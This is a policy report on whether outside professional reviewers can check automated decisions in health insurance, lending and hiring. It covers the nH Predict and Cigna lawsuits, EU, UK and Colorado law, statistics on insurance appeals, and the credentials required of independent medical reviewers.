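# Professional review bodies as oversight of automated decisions in medicine, finance and hiring

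## Automated decisions, appeals and professional bodies

Insurers, lenders and employers make automated decisions about who receives treatment, credit or a job. An automated decision here is one about a person that software makes or largely settles, even if an employee formally signs it. The deploying organisation is the insurer, lender or employer that uses the software and is responsible for the decision. One possible check is to let a person who disputes a decision take it to a reviewer who holds a professional credential and answers to the standards of their profession rather than to the deploying organisation. American health insurance already has a working version, in which doctors outside the insurer re-examine its denials. Lending and hiring have only parts of such a system.

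### Three decisions and who signed them

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The insurer used a program called nH Predict, which compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Lokken's estate sued in 2023. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth improperly delegated the review of claims to the program in its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the US public insurance scheme for older people. This remains an allegation, and the US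 District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14, 2026 to file expert evidence in support of a class action.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a hypothetical woman whose loan application is rejected by a lender's algorithm. The lender gives her the reasons, an insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio, but she cannot check whether it read her data correctly, whether a different figure would have changed the result, or how similar applicants fared.

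In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, reached a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup. According to Stewart, the company's hiring software systematically filtered out applicants over 55, and the EEOC could show this because it could compare results across many applicants. The applicants appear in the record only as a group.

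Software enters these decisions at different points. In Lokken's case it produced a forecast that staff then used. A credit system typically compares a score with a threshold, and that comparison is more or less the decision. Hiring software removes applicants before a recruiter chooses among the rest, so the recruiter's approval of the shortlist does not cover the applicants who were removed.

Deploying organisations often answer that a human made the final decision. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* quotes UnitedHealth as replying to the lawsuit that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that AI does not. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents of naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the program, set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth's reply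 may well be true, but if the people who prepare the file get into trouble for departing from the forecast, a medical director's signature on every denial shows who is formally responsible and rather little about how the decision was reached.

There are other reasons a professional might sign off on a decision without properly reviewing it. In a separate lawsuit, patients allege that a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second, which is too fast to read a medical file. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients want to sue on behalf of 3 million people. Even without targets or time pressure, reviewers can be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to question it.

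Whether a decision was automated is a question of fact about how the work is done: how often the signer departs from the output, how long the signer spends, what else the signer sees, and what happens to someone who disagrees. The Minnesota court treated it this way when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether the company designed nH Predict "to supplant physician decision-making", as National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports. The same dispute has reached public insurance. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, uses AI to help review requests for certain treatments before Medicare will pay for them. The agency in charge says that licensed clinicians decide every recommendation against payment. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital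 rights group, alleges inappropriately high denial rates and has sued for records of the pilot's design and safeguards. Without such records, outsiders can hardly tell whether clinicians are making the decisions or only signing off on the AI's output.

### Checking, reviewing and auditing

Discussions of "human oversight" tend to conflate three jobs that differ in when they are done, what they examine and who employs the person doing them.

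An employee who checks the software's outputs works for the organisation that uses it and acts before the affected person is told the decision. UnitedHealth says its medical directors do this. An appeal reviewer re-examines a single decision after someone has disputed it. A system auditor studies how the software performs over many cases, whether or not anyone has complained.

Checks before release, audits and appeal reviews cannot replace one another. The iTutorGroup pattern was visible only in aggregate. An appeal reviewer looking at one rejected application might have seen nothing odd, since employers reject most applicants. Conversely, a program that forecasts lengths of stay could be accurate on average over six million patients, and satisfy an auditor, while being badly wrong about a particular 91-year-old with two fractures, and the audit would not have got him another day of paid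 care. Stewart likewise notes that auditing works at the level of populations, whereas a person with a grievance needs to contest a single result. The appeal reviewer is the main subject here. The other two matter mostly because organisations may point to a check before release, or to a clean audit, when a person has asked for a fresh look at one case.

### What a professional body does

A professional body sets the conditions of entry to an occupation, writes standards of conduct for its members, and disciplines those who breach them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes these standards as binding on all members and enforced by supervisory bodies through peer review. He also notes that, after a medical error, a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish only how far the individual doctor's performance met professional standards,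 and leaves scrutiny of the hospital as a whole to others.

Regulators, ombudsmen and trade associations do similar work and are easily mistaken for professional bodies. A regulator acts for the state under statutory powers and usually targets organisations. US state medical boards are government bodies, but this report counts them as professional bodies because they license and discipline doctors. An ombudsman takes complaints from individuals, as an appeal reviewer does, but need not belong to any profession. In many countries ombudsmen have no formal power to impose sanctions, though Bovens thinks they can still be very effective at securing redress. A trade association represents the interests of its member companies. It may publish a code of practice, but a company it expels can generally carry on trading, whereas a doctor who loses a licence cannot practise.

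Of the bodies that resemble a professional review body, a company's own appeals board is the most easily mistaken for one because it can closely copy the procedure. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, discusses the Oversight Board that Meta created to hear appeals about content on its platforms. The board has a charter, issues reasoned opinions and aims to set precedents. Abiri grants that such procedures can reduce arbitrariness, but objects that they can make the way a company exercises its power more acceptable without showing why the company should hold that power. A professional body does not fully meet this objection either, since nobody elects it, but its standards do come from outside the company under review. Some in-house boards have nothing to do with appeals. UnitedHealth has an internal AI review board, and the items it must now hand over include documents about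 the board and the names of its members, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

Professional discipline is limited by what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, and therefore whom to blame. This matters for software because an automated denial involves the designers, the executive who set a target, the staff who prepared the file and the doctor who signed it. A medical board can discipline the doctor, but not the designers or the executive unless they are also doctors.

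### Accountability, and five questions that follow from it

Bovens complains that "accountability" has become a word nobody can be against, and proposes a narrow meaning. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and "the actor may face consequences". Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular forum scrutinising it. Consultation does not meet it either, because it happens before the decision and accountability comes after. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" to avoid excluding ombudsmen, whose findings other institutions enforce.

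Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but his definition applies fairly easily to private companies. Professional review involves two such relationships. The deploying organisation accounts to the appeal reviewer for its decision, and the reviewer accounts to a professional body for the quality of the review. Either can fail on its own, for example if a conscientious reviewer has no power to change anything, or if a reviewer with that power answers to nobody.

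Five questions come out of the definition, with one addition:

1. How do cases arrive? An obligation to explain means little until something triggers it, and in an appeal the trigger is the affected person. The plaintiffs in the Lokken case allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% ever appealed.
2. Who may review? A forum that passes judgement needs the competence to do so, whether that means knowledge of medicine, of lending, of statistics or of some mixture.
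3. Who appoints and pays the reviewer? This is the addition. Bovens does not require the forum to be independent, and he allows that an actor may take on the obligation voluntarily, as with a voluntary audit. Abiri supplies what is missing when he makes impartial review a condition of people accepting a system's authority.
4. How does the reviewer examine a case? Explaining, justifying and answering questions all depend on what the organisation must disclose and on how far the reviewer may substitute a fresh judgement for the original one.
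5. What follows from a ruling? The consequences could be a reversed decision, a change to the software, a penalty, or nothing. Bovens counts the power to block or amend a decision among them.

Stewart reaches a list much like Bovens's by sorting the ways in which a challenge to an algorithm can fail. The person may get no reason, get a reason but no evidence with which to test it, have evidence but no forum to take it to, find a forum that has no standards for deciding, or win and see nothing corrected. Stewart's categories leave out the reviewer's qualifications and who pays the reviewer, the points on which a professional body would have most to contribute.

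### Where the proposal came from

The idea of a profession to review automated decisions goes back at least to 2013. In *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences*, an extract from their book *Big Data*, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier predicted that decisions based on very large datasets would become too complex for anyone to trace, and called for a new profession of "algorithmists". These experts in computer science, mathematics and statistics would vow to be impartial and keep confidentiality, as accountants do. In a dispute, they would have access to the algorithms and datasets behind the decision. The profession would regulate itself through a code of conduct, backed by tough liability rules. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier hoped this market-oriented approach might prevent more intrusive regulation.

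Algorithmists can be internal or external. Internal ones work for the organisation, vet its analyses before they go live, and are the first contact for anyone who feels harmed. Their role is modelled on the in-house data-protection representative that German law requires of companies above a certain size. External ones audit companies when a court or regulator demands it, but they also take companies on as clients and certify their products. People who believe a prediction has harmed them, such as a patient rejected for surgery or an applicant denied a mortgage, can turn to algorithmists for help with an appeal, much as they turn to lawyers.

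It seems a mistake to put the checker, the auditor and the appellant's adviser into one occupation. A firm that certifies a lender's scoring system one year and helps a rejected borrower challenge it the next has a conflict of interest, and Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier offer only the vow and the threat of lawsuits to manage it. Their algorithmist helps the patient argue an appeal, but they do not describe the forum that hears it or say who decides it. The breadth of knowledge they ask for is also a worry. Praxagora's *Looking ahead to a world of data-dominated decisions*, a review of the book, cites Brigitte Piniewski's view that the role is too big for one person, who would need to know enough about fields such as biology to recognise an absurd result.

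The American law professor Frank Pasquale started from existing professions. In an early version of his argument, in Nesta's *Shadow of the smart machine*, he wanted doctors who use software to be able to inspect its input data, restrict the settings in which it is used and demand results that avoid disparate impacts, which fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Pasquale (2019), in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, then argued that health care and education need autonomous professionals standing between the technology and the patient or student. His 2020 book, *The New Laws of Robotics*, turned this into a general rule. The first of its four laws is that AI should complement professionals and not replace them; the fourth is that a system must always indicate who created, controls and owns it.

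His reasons concern both knowledge and power. People disagree about what counts as success in medicine or teaching, and a program that optimises one measure of it settles the dispute in favour of whoever chose that measure. Many separate professionals can disagree and correct one another. In the interview *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, Pasquale and Vaheesan discuss the case for professional rather than corporate governance. Pasquale gives an example close to an appeal, in which a teacher is available to review a test that an AI has graded badly.

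The teacher, however, works for the school, and UnitedHealth's medical directors are also professionals standing between a machine and a patient. The argument therefore depends on the professionals being "autonomous", and on who protects that autonomy when an employer would rather not. Squitieri makes a similar point in *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, a review of the book. Pasquale expects professional associations to adopt much of his programme voluntarily, but those that do so raise the cost of their members' labour relative to machines, and their competitors may not follow. Squitieri finds little detail on who would enforce the laws instead, beyond a general reliance on federal agencies. The laws also include no procedure for an outside appeal.

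*Living with AI and emerging technologies*, published in early 2024 by BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, mainly recommends that every technologist in a high-stakes IT role, especially in AI, be a registered professional who meets independent standards of ethics, accountability and competence. BCS, which has around 70,000 members, also wants organisations to publish their policies on the ethical use of AI, chief executives to share accountability, and technologists to have protected routes for whistleblowing. The background is the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters based on computer-generated evidence. In *BCS Warns Against 'AI Version' of Post Office Scandal* (Turner, 2024), BCS's chief executive noted that doctors have a register and can be removed from it, and asked why the same shouldn't apply to AI professionals.

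BCS supported the case with a 2023 survey answered by 1,304 of its members. About 19% had faced an ethical challenge at work in the previous year, and 41% of those who described their employer's response said they had received no support. The survey also found that 81% think it important for technologists to show their ethical credentials through recognised standards, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who join a professional body presumably think well of professional standards. The wider public seems to agree, though. Engineering Council's *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report* (2025) reports a YouGov poll of over 2,000 UK adults, 85% of whom favoured a compulsory public register for IT professionals whose systems affect the public.

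BCS has since extended its Chartered IT Professional standard to recognise expertise in AI, according to its *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community*, but it is still asking policymakers to make registration compulsory. Participants in BCS's *CIO network ethics professionalism and trust* thought that getting practitioners to take part might need legislation, and worried that discipline could make scapegoats of people who had made an honest mistake.

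A compulsory register would help with the problem of many hands, because a tribunal could then discipline the engineers who build a system like nH Predict as well as the doctors who sign its denials. But the register would cover only the people who make and run systems. BCS gives its technologists a route for raising concerns but does not propose a way for patients, borrowers or job applicants to dispute individual decisions.

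## How a contested decision reaches an outside reviewer

A person who wants an outsider to review a decision usually has to appeal within the deploying organisation first. The organisation sends a notice of the decision, ideally with reasons. If the internal appeal fails, the person can seek outside review within a deadline and sometimes for a fee. Many laws on automated decisions provide only for the internal stage, so the person gets little more than a review by another employee. The main routes at the end of 2026 compare as follows.

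| Law | Decisions covered | Who looks again first | Where the case can go outside | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Affordable Care Act | Health insurers' denials | Another reviewer for the insurer | Independent clinicians, for medical disputes | In force |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Denials by private Medicare plans | Another reviewer for the insurer | Independent reviewer, automatically | In force |
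| US state laws on AI in claims review | Denials on medical grounds | The insurer's clinician, before the denial goes out | No new route | In force in several states |
| US credit notice laws | Refusals of credit | Nobody has to | Regulator or court, on whether the lender broke the law | In force |
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Someone at the organisation | Data protection authority or court | In force |
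| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Serious decisions without meaningful human involvement | Someone at the organisation | Data protection regulator or court | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems | Nobody; the right is to an explanation | Regulator | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Decisions that software materially influences | Someone the organisation designates | None; the attorney general enforces | Starts January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |

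### Health insurance

The Affordable Care Act (ACA), the US health reform law of 2010, sets out the fullest sequence of steps. An insurer that refuses to pay must send a written notice with its reason, the plan terms or medical criteria behind it, and instructions for appealing. The patient can request the claim file free of charge and has 180 days after the notice to appeal to the insurer, which must normally answer within 30 days if the treatment has not happened yet and within 60 if it has. The insurer's own employees may decide the appeal and advise on it, but the person who decides it cannot be the original decision-maker or a subordinate of theirs. That person must consult a suitably qualified clinician if the dispute depends on medical judgement.

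If the insurer upholds the denial, the patient has four months to ask for external review. In urgent cases, the patient can request external review at the same time as the insurer's internal appeal. The case goes to an independent review organization (IRO), a company that supplies clinicians to review denials. The IRO normally has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in an urgent case, and the insurer must comply with the result. The patient pays nothing under the federal process and at most a $25 filing fee under a state one. External review mostly covers denials that involve medical judgement, so a dispute over whether the plan includes a service generally stays with the insurer or goes to court.

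When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) from KFF, a US health policy research organisation. There is no automatic referral in the ACA marketplace, where people buy their own insurance, or in Medicaid managed care, where private insurers cover people on low incomes under a public scheme.

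Patients whose plan decides to stop paying for a nursing home stay, as Gene Lokken's did, have a separate and faster route. The facility must notify them at least two days before coverage ends, and they have until noon on the day before it ends to request a review from an outside body under contract to Medicare, without first appealing to the plan. That can leave about a day to act, which is little time for a 91-year-old with a broken leg. A family that misses the deadline may have to pay for care while it disputes the decision.

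A patient can use any of these routes whether or not software made the denial. The patient does not have to show that nH Predict or a similar tool decided the case, and the insurer gains nothing at this stage by replying that a medical director signed the denial. This seems a considerable advantage over laws specific to automated decisions, under which the person may have to win an argument about how the organisation works before anyone looks at the case.

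Several US states have passed laws about software in claims review. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Texas has banned the use of automated systems to make such denials, wholly or partly, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required insurers' medical directors to review each of these denials individually.

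These laws require a clinician to review the patient's file before a denial is issued. The clinician works for the insurer or its contractor, so the laws regulate internal review and leave external review unchanged. Requiring individual review of each denial does at least address the kind of batch denial alleged against Cigna. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to self-funded employer plans, in which the employer pays claims itself. These plans cover most insured Americans under 65, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Their members do have access to external review under the ACA.

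### Credit and hiring

An American lender that rejects an applicant must notify them within 30 days of receiving their completed application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. Under the same act, the applicant can request a free copy within 60 days and dispute errors, which the agency generally has 30 days to investigate.

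Neither law requires the lender to reconsider. An applicant can have an error in their credit report corrected and apply again, or can complain to a regulator or sue if the lender discriminated or sent a defective notice. No outsider reviews whether the refusal was sound. Job applicants have even less protection, because US federal law gives them no general right to be told why they were rejected.

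The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies across all three sectors. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the regulation permits such a decision, for example because the person consented, that person can usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The organisation must normally respond within a month and free of charge. But under Article 22, the human intervention is "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the processing. A person who is still unhappy can go to a data protection authority or a court. Both are outside the organisation, but they decide whether it handled personal data lawfully, so a lender can lose the case without having to grant the loan.

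The word "solely" leaves an obvious gap, because a company could have an employee approve each output. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court treated only the bank as the decision-maker, the applicant could have learned little about the score, because the bank did not know how the agency had reached it. The ruling is less obviously useful against an employer that ranks applicants with its own software and can point to some judgement by a recruiter.

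In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction on automated decisions. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and offer human intervention. The person who intervenes comes from the organisation, but a rejected borrower can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is independent of the lender.

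Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including many used in credit scoring and recruitment, a right to an explanation from the deploying organisation. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it need not reconsider the decision. The EU has postponed its main requirements for these systems to December 2027. Because Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, people can probably make little use of it before then.

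### Colorado's law

Colorado has the closest thing in the United States to a general right to have automated decisions reviewed. It passed an AI act in 2024 but repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. A person who gets an adverse outcome that software materially influenced must receive, within 30 days, a plain-language account of the decision and the software's role. They can then ask to have inaccurate data corrected and request "meaningful human review".

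Under the statute, the reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the job, look at the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. These requirements are reasonable, but the statute also defines the reviewer as someone "designated by the deployer" and requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A person who is refused a review cannot sue under the statute, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

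The attorney general's drafts added some distance between the reviewer and the original decision. Under the August 2026 version, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes it, employers would have had ten days to confirm a request and 45 to complete the review. The reviewer would, "whenever feasible", be neither the original decision-maker nor a subordinate of that person. Health insurers' internal appeals follow a similar rule, but without the feasibility exception. The October draft allowed reviewers to be internal or external, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), so an employer could have sent cases to an outside professional, though the draft gave it no particular reason to do so.

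That draft also proposed a useful way to decide when a human signature counts. If a decision-maker sees a tool's score or ranking and the decision matches it, the law would presume that the tool materially influenced the decision. An employer could rebut this presumption only by producing evidence. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an applicant may struggle to find out whether the recruiter played any part in the decision.

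The effect of the commercial exception depends on who has to justify using it. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the US securities industry, asked that companies be allowed to refuse review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card denials and rejected job applications, where review would be commercially unreasonable, provided that they disclosed the criteria behind the denial. This would have removed the right to review from the cases decided mostly by software. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules Colorado adopted on November 19 require a company to support a refusal with specific evidence. The cost of review and the availability of qualified staff still count as factors, along with the potential harm to the consumer, so a bank with a million applications could argue that review is commercially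 unreasonable.

Colorado's law mostly excludes health insurance. It treats insurers already subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business. It also exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Those organisations include health insurers and most hospitals. Hospitals that use software to decide who gets financial help with a bill must still tell patients how to request human review, where that applies.

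The attorney general may also be unable to enforce the law when it takes effect. The AI company xAI has challenged it, and a court order prevents enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion. The company has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion and might not file it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). California's own rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as the law (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). They offer another route to a human reviewer, but a business can again comply by using its own reviewer.

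### Enough to appeal and enough to win

A person needs much less information to open a review of a decision than to get it overturned, but laws on notices and reasons tend to treat information as something a person either has or lacks.

To make an appeal, people need to know that the organisation has decided against them, roughly why, where to send it and by when. Under laws that apply only to automated decisions, they also need to know software was involved. The rejected borrower in Stewart's example already has the lender's reasons and lacks only somewhere to send the appeal.

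To overturn a loan refusal, an applicant needs evidence that it was wrong, and what counts as evidence depends on the kind of mistake. If the lender used the wrong debt figure, she needs to see that figure and produce a statement showing the right one. If the figures are correct but she objects that the system penalises short credit histories too heavily, her own documents will not help much. She would need to know how similar borrowers fared and whether they repaid, which no individual notice contains. Colorado's law makes almost the same distinction. It lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

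The EU court came close to the second threshold in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet that requirement, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might. Such an explanation could show a borrower which fact to dispute, but it would not show that the rule itself was good.

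The credit agency had also invoked trade secrets. The court held that a company should give the disputed material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This suggests a sensible arrangement for professional review, in which the reviewer can demand the file, the person needs only enough information to start a review, and nobody has to publish the model. If the reviewer sees only what the two sides choose to send, the person has to meet the higher threshold alone.

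Patients are better placed to contest an automated decision than borrowers or job applicants. A rejected job applicant may not even know what the software measured, whereas a patient's doctor holds the records and can explain why the treatment is necessary, and the insurer has to disclose its criteria. A clinician can therefore judge whether a patient needs another week of rehabilitation without examining the program that predicted they wouldn't.

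### How many denials get appealed

The best figures on how many people use these routes come from American health insurance. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorization (the approval they require before treatment) in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, about 470,000, and did not appeal the other 3.6 million or so. About 380,000 of the appeals (80.7%) succeeded at least partly.

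Insurers made most of these reversals themselves, so the 80.7% mostly reflects how often they changed their own decisions on appeal. It is weak evidence of how often independent reviewers overturn insurers. Only the roughly 90,000 appeals that insurers rejected outright, plus any they granted only in part, would have gone on to the independent reviewer.

We can't apply the 80.7% reversal rate to the denials nobody appealed, because people with strong cases and supportive doctors are presumably more likely to appeal. KFF also notes that a reversal can mean that the appeal supplied a document missing from the original request. But the unappealed group is so large that even a much lower rate would matter. If one in ten of those 3.6 million denials would have been overturned on appeal, that would be about 360,000 reversals, nearly as many as actually occurred.

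Appeal and reversal rates vary widely between insurers. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed denials, while Centene reversed 95.5%. The average appeal rate is far above the 0.2% that the plaintiffs in the Lokken case allege, but the federal data do not separate rehabilitation from other services, so they cannot confirm or refute that claim.

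Insurers selling marketplace plans through HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. KFF counts at least 262,982 appeals, or about 0.3% of denials. The insurers upheld roughly two thirds of the denials on appeal. At least 5,881 cases went on to external review, about one for every 14,500 denials. The true number of external reviews is somewhat higher because the government withholds counts below ten.

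The marketplace figures are not directly comparable with those for Medicare Advantage because they cover bills sent after treatment, when the patient has already had the care and may not be the one who loses money. Many of the denials were also unsuitable for review by outside clinicians. Lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denying in-network claims, against 25% for administrative reasons such as duplicate or late claims and 36% for "other". The number of denials that could have gone to external review is therefore well below 85 million, though the data do not show how far below.

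Comparable figures on appeals don't seem to exist for lending or hiring, because the laws in those sectors rarely create a formal appeal.

### What might raise the number

Automatic referral has the best evidence behind it, although that evidence is thin. In the 2025 data that KFF collected from the largest insurers, Medicare Advantage plans, which have automatic referral, reversed 67% of appealed denials. Medicaid managed care plans reversed 47% and marketplace plans 43%, and neither has automatic referral. The 67% covers only non-urgent requests, and fewer insurers than the 80.7% for 2024. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the prospect of an outside reviewer may make Medicare Advantage plans review their own denials more carefully.

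Figures for individual companies give mixed support to the idea that insurers reverse more denials when referral to an outside reviewer is automatic. As expected, Centene reversed over 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, where referral is automatic, and 54% in the marketplace, where it is not. But UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid managed care, which has no automatic referral. Patients, services and paperwork also differ between the schemes, and nobody appears to have separated the effects of these differences from that of referral.

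Automatic referral starts only after a first appeal, so it doesn't help the 88.5% who never appeal. It could still send many more cases to external review. If insurers had referred every marketplace denial they upheld in 2024, and all had been eligible, reviewers would have received about 166,000 cases, roughly 28 times as many as they did. Referring every denial, appealed or not, would require more clinicians than could plausibly be available. Reviewing a random sample of the unappealed denials would cost less and give some idea of how many were wrong.

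Many people do not know that they can appeal to an outside reviewer. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. The share who believed they had this right was 34% among marketplace enrollees and 58% among people with Medicare. Only one in ten of those who reported an insurance problem had filed a formal appeal, so quite a few people presumably know about the right but don't use it. Clearer notices could inform more people, but they would not give people who are ill the time, records or energy to appeal.

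The annual reports that Colorado's law requires from the attorney general will count enforcement actions and chances given to companies to fix violations, but they need not count how many people asked for a review or how many succeeded. Colorado could otherwise have been a good test, because its October draft would have required unusually detailed notices, with the main reasons, any score used and the data behind it.

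Help from another person addresses the problem of evidence more directly. A doctor's office that files the appeal already has the records, and a trained adviser knows which ones matter. The ACA created grants for state programmes that help people with appeals. The gap between CVS and Kaiser suggests that something about plans, or the doctors who deal with them, has a large effect on who appeals. KFF's figures do not show what it is, or why the Medicare Advantage appeal rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, so it would be premature to credit any particular form of help.

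AI-drafted appeals are the newest option. KFF mentions tools that help patients and doctors contest denials, and some services write the letter for free. A language model can turn a denial notice and a few facts into a competent letter in minutes, which should make it much easier to open a review. It helps less with winning the review if the appeal lacks a necessary scan or doctor's opinion. There is little evidence so far that these tools reach people who would otherwise have given up, and the early users may well be people who would have appealed anyway.

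If the tools spread, outside reviewers will need far more capacity. One percent of 2024's marketplace denials would be 850,000 cases, and the reviewers received about 6,000. Lenders and employers facing a similar rise in requests could also argue that human review is not commercially reasonable at that volume.

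## How reviewers are credentialed

External review can grow only as fast as the supply of qualified reviewers, which depends on the credentials the rules require. American health insurance has the most detailed rules. A doctor who reviews an insurer's denial generally needs a licence, certification in a specialty, recent experience of treating patients and an acceptable disciplinary record, and usually works through an accredited independent review organisation (IRO). These rules do not require the doctor to be able to judge software. Credentials in judging software are mostly new and voluntary, and do not require any knowledge of medicine, lending or recruitment.

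### Medical reviewers

A model law and a private accreditor set the requirements for medical reviewers. State insurance regulators wrote the model law, the *Uniform Health Carrier External Review Model Act* (2010), through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and its Section 13 sets the minimum qualifications. The Affordable Care Act (ACA) requires states to follow the model act in substance or use a federal process. The accreditor, URAC, inspects independent review organizations (IROs) against standards that incorporate the model act, according to URAC's *Revised Standards Meet Needs From Health Care Reform Changes*.

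NAIRO's *Understanding the Vital Role, Challenges, and Opportunities of Independent Medical Review Services* (2022) describes URAC's rules for individual reviewers in detail. NAIRO is the IROs' trade association, so it has an interest in making its members look well qualified, but it gives rule numbers for several of the requirements it reports. Iowa's statute, which Counsel Stack's *External Review of Health Care Coverage Decisions* reproduces, follows the model act closely. URAC's and Iowa's requirements compare as follows.

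| Requirement | Model act, in Iowa's version | URAC's rules, as NAIRO reported them in 2022 | Who grants or confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Unrestricted, in any US state | Current and unrestricted, in any US state | State licensing board |
| Specialty certification | Doctors need it in the area under review | IRO checks it where it applies | Specialty board |
| Experience | Recent or current treatment of the same or a similar condition | Five years of direct care, with some in the past three years | IRO, from the reviewer's work history |
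| Match to the case | Expert in treating the patient's condition | Same type of licence and same or similar specialty as the treating clinician | IRO |
| Disciplinary record | Nothing that raises a substantial question about competence or character | IRO checks for disciplinary action and sanctions | Licensing boards, hospitals and government agencies |

Iowa's statute sets no minimum number of years of experience. A doctor who has treated a condition for two years and still treats it could qualify under the statute, but not under URAC's rules. URAC's stricter rules probably apply to most external reviews, because the ACA requires accredited IROs and URAC is the main accreditor.

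NAIRO also reports that the model act excludes reviewers with any history of sanctions or discipline. Iowa's version excludes reviewers only if the action raises "a substantial question" about their physical, mental or professional competence or their moral character, so a doctor whom a board once fined for late paperwork could presumably still review. However, Iowa counts pending cases as well as finished ones.

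URAC may have changed its five-year and three-year experience requirements since NAIRO described them in July 2022. NAIRO's paper cites rule numbers that match URAC's *IRO Comprehensive Review v5.2 Stds at a Glance* (2020). In autumn 2022, URAC published an outline of version 6, which renumbers the rules (URAC, 2022). The outline still includes a credentialing programme and additional qualifications for external reviewers, but it doesn't give the years of experience required.

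Reviewers must have provided direct care within the past three years, which excludes doctors who gave up practice long ago to review claims full time. The rule also shrinks the pool of reviewers, since practising specialists have limited time for reviews and retired ones qualify for only a few years. Expanding external review would require recruiting more practising doctors or relaxing this rule.

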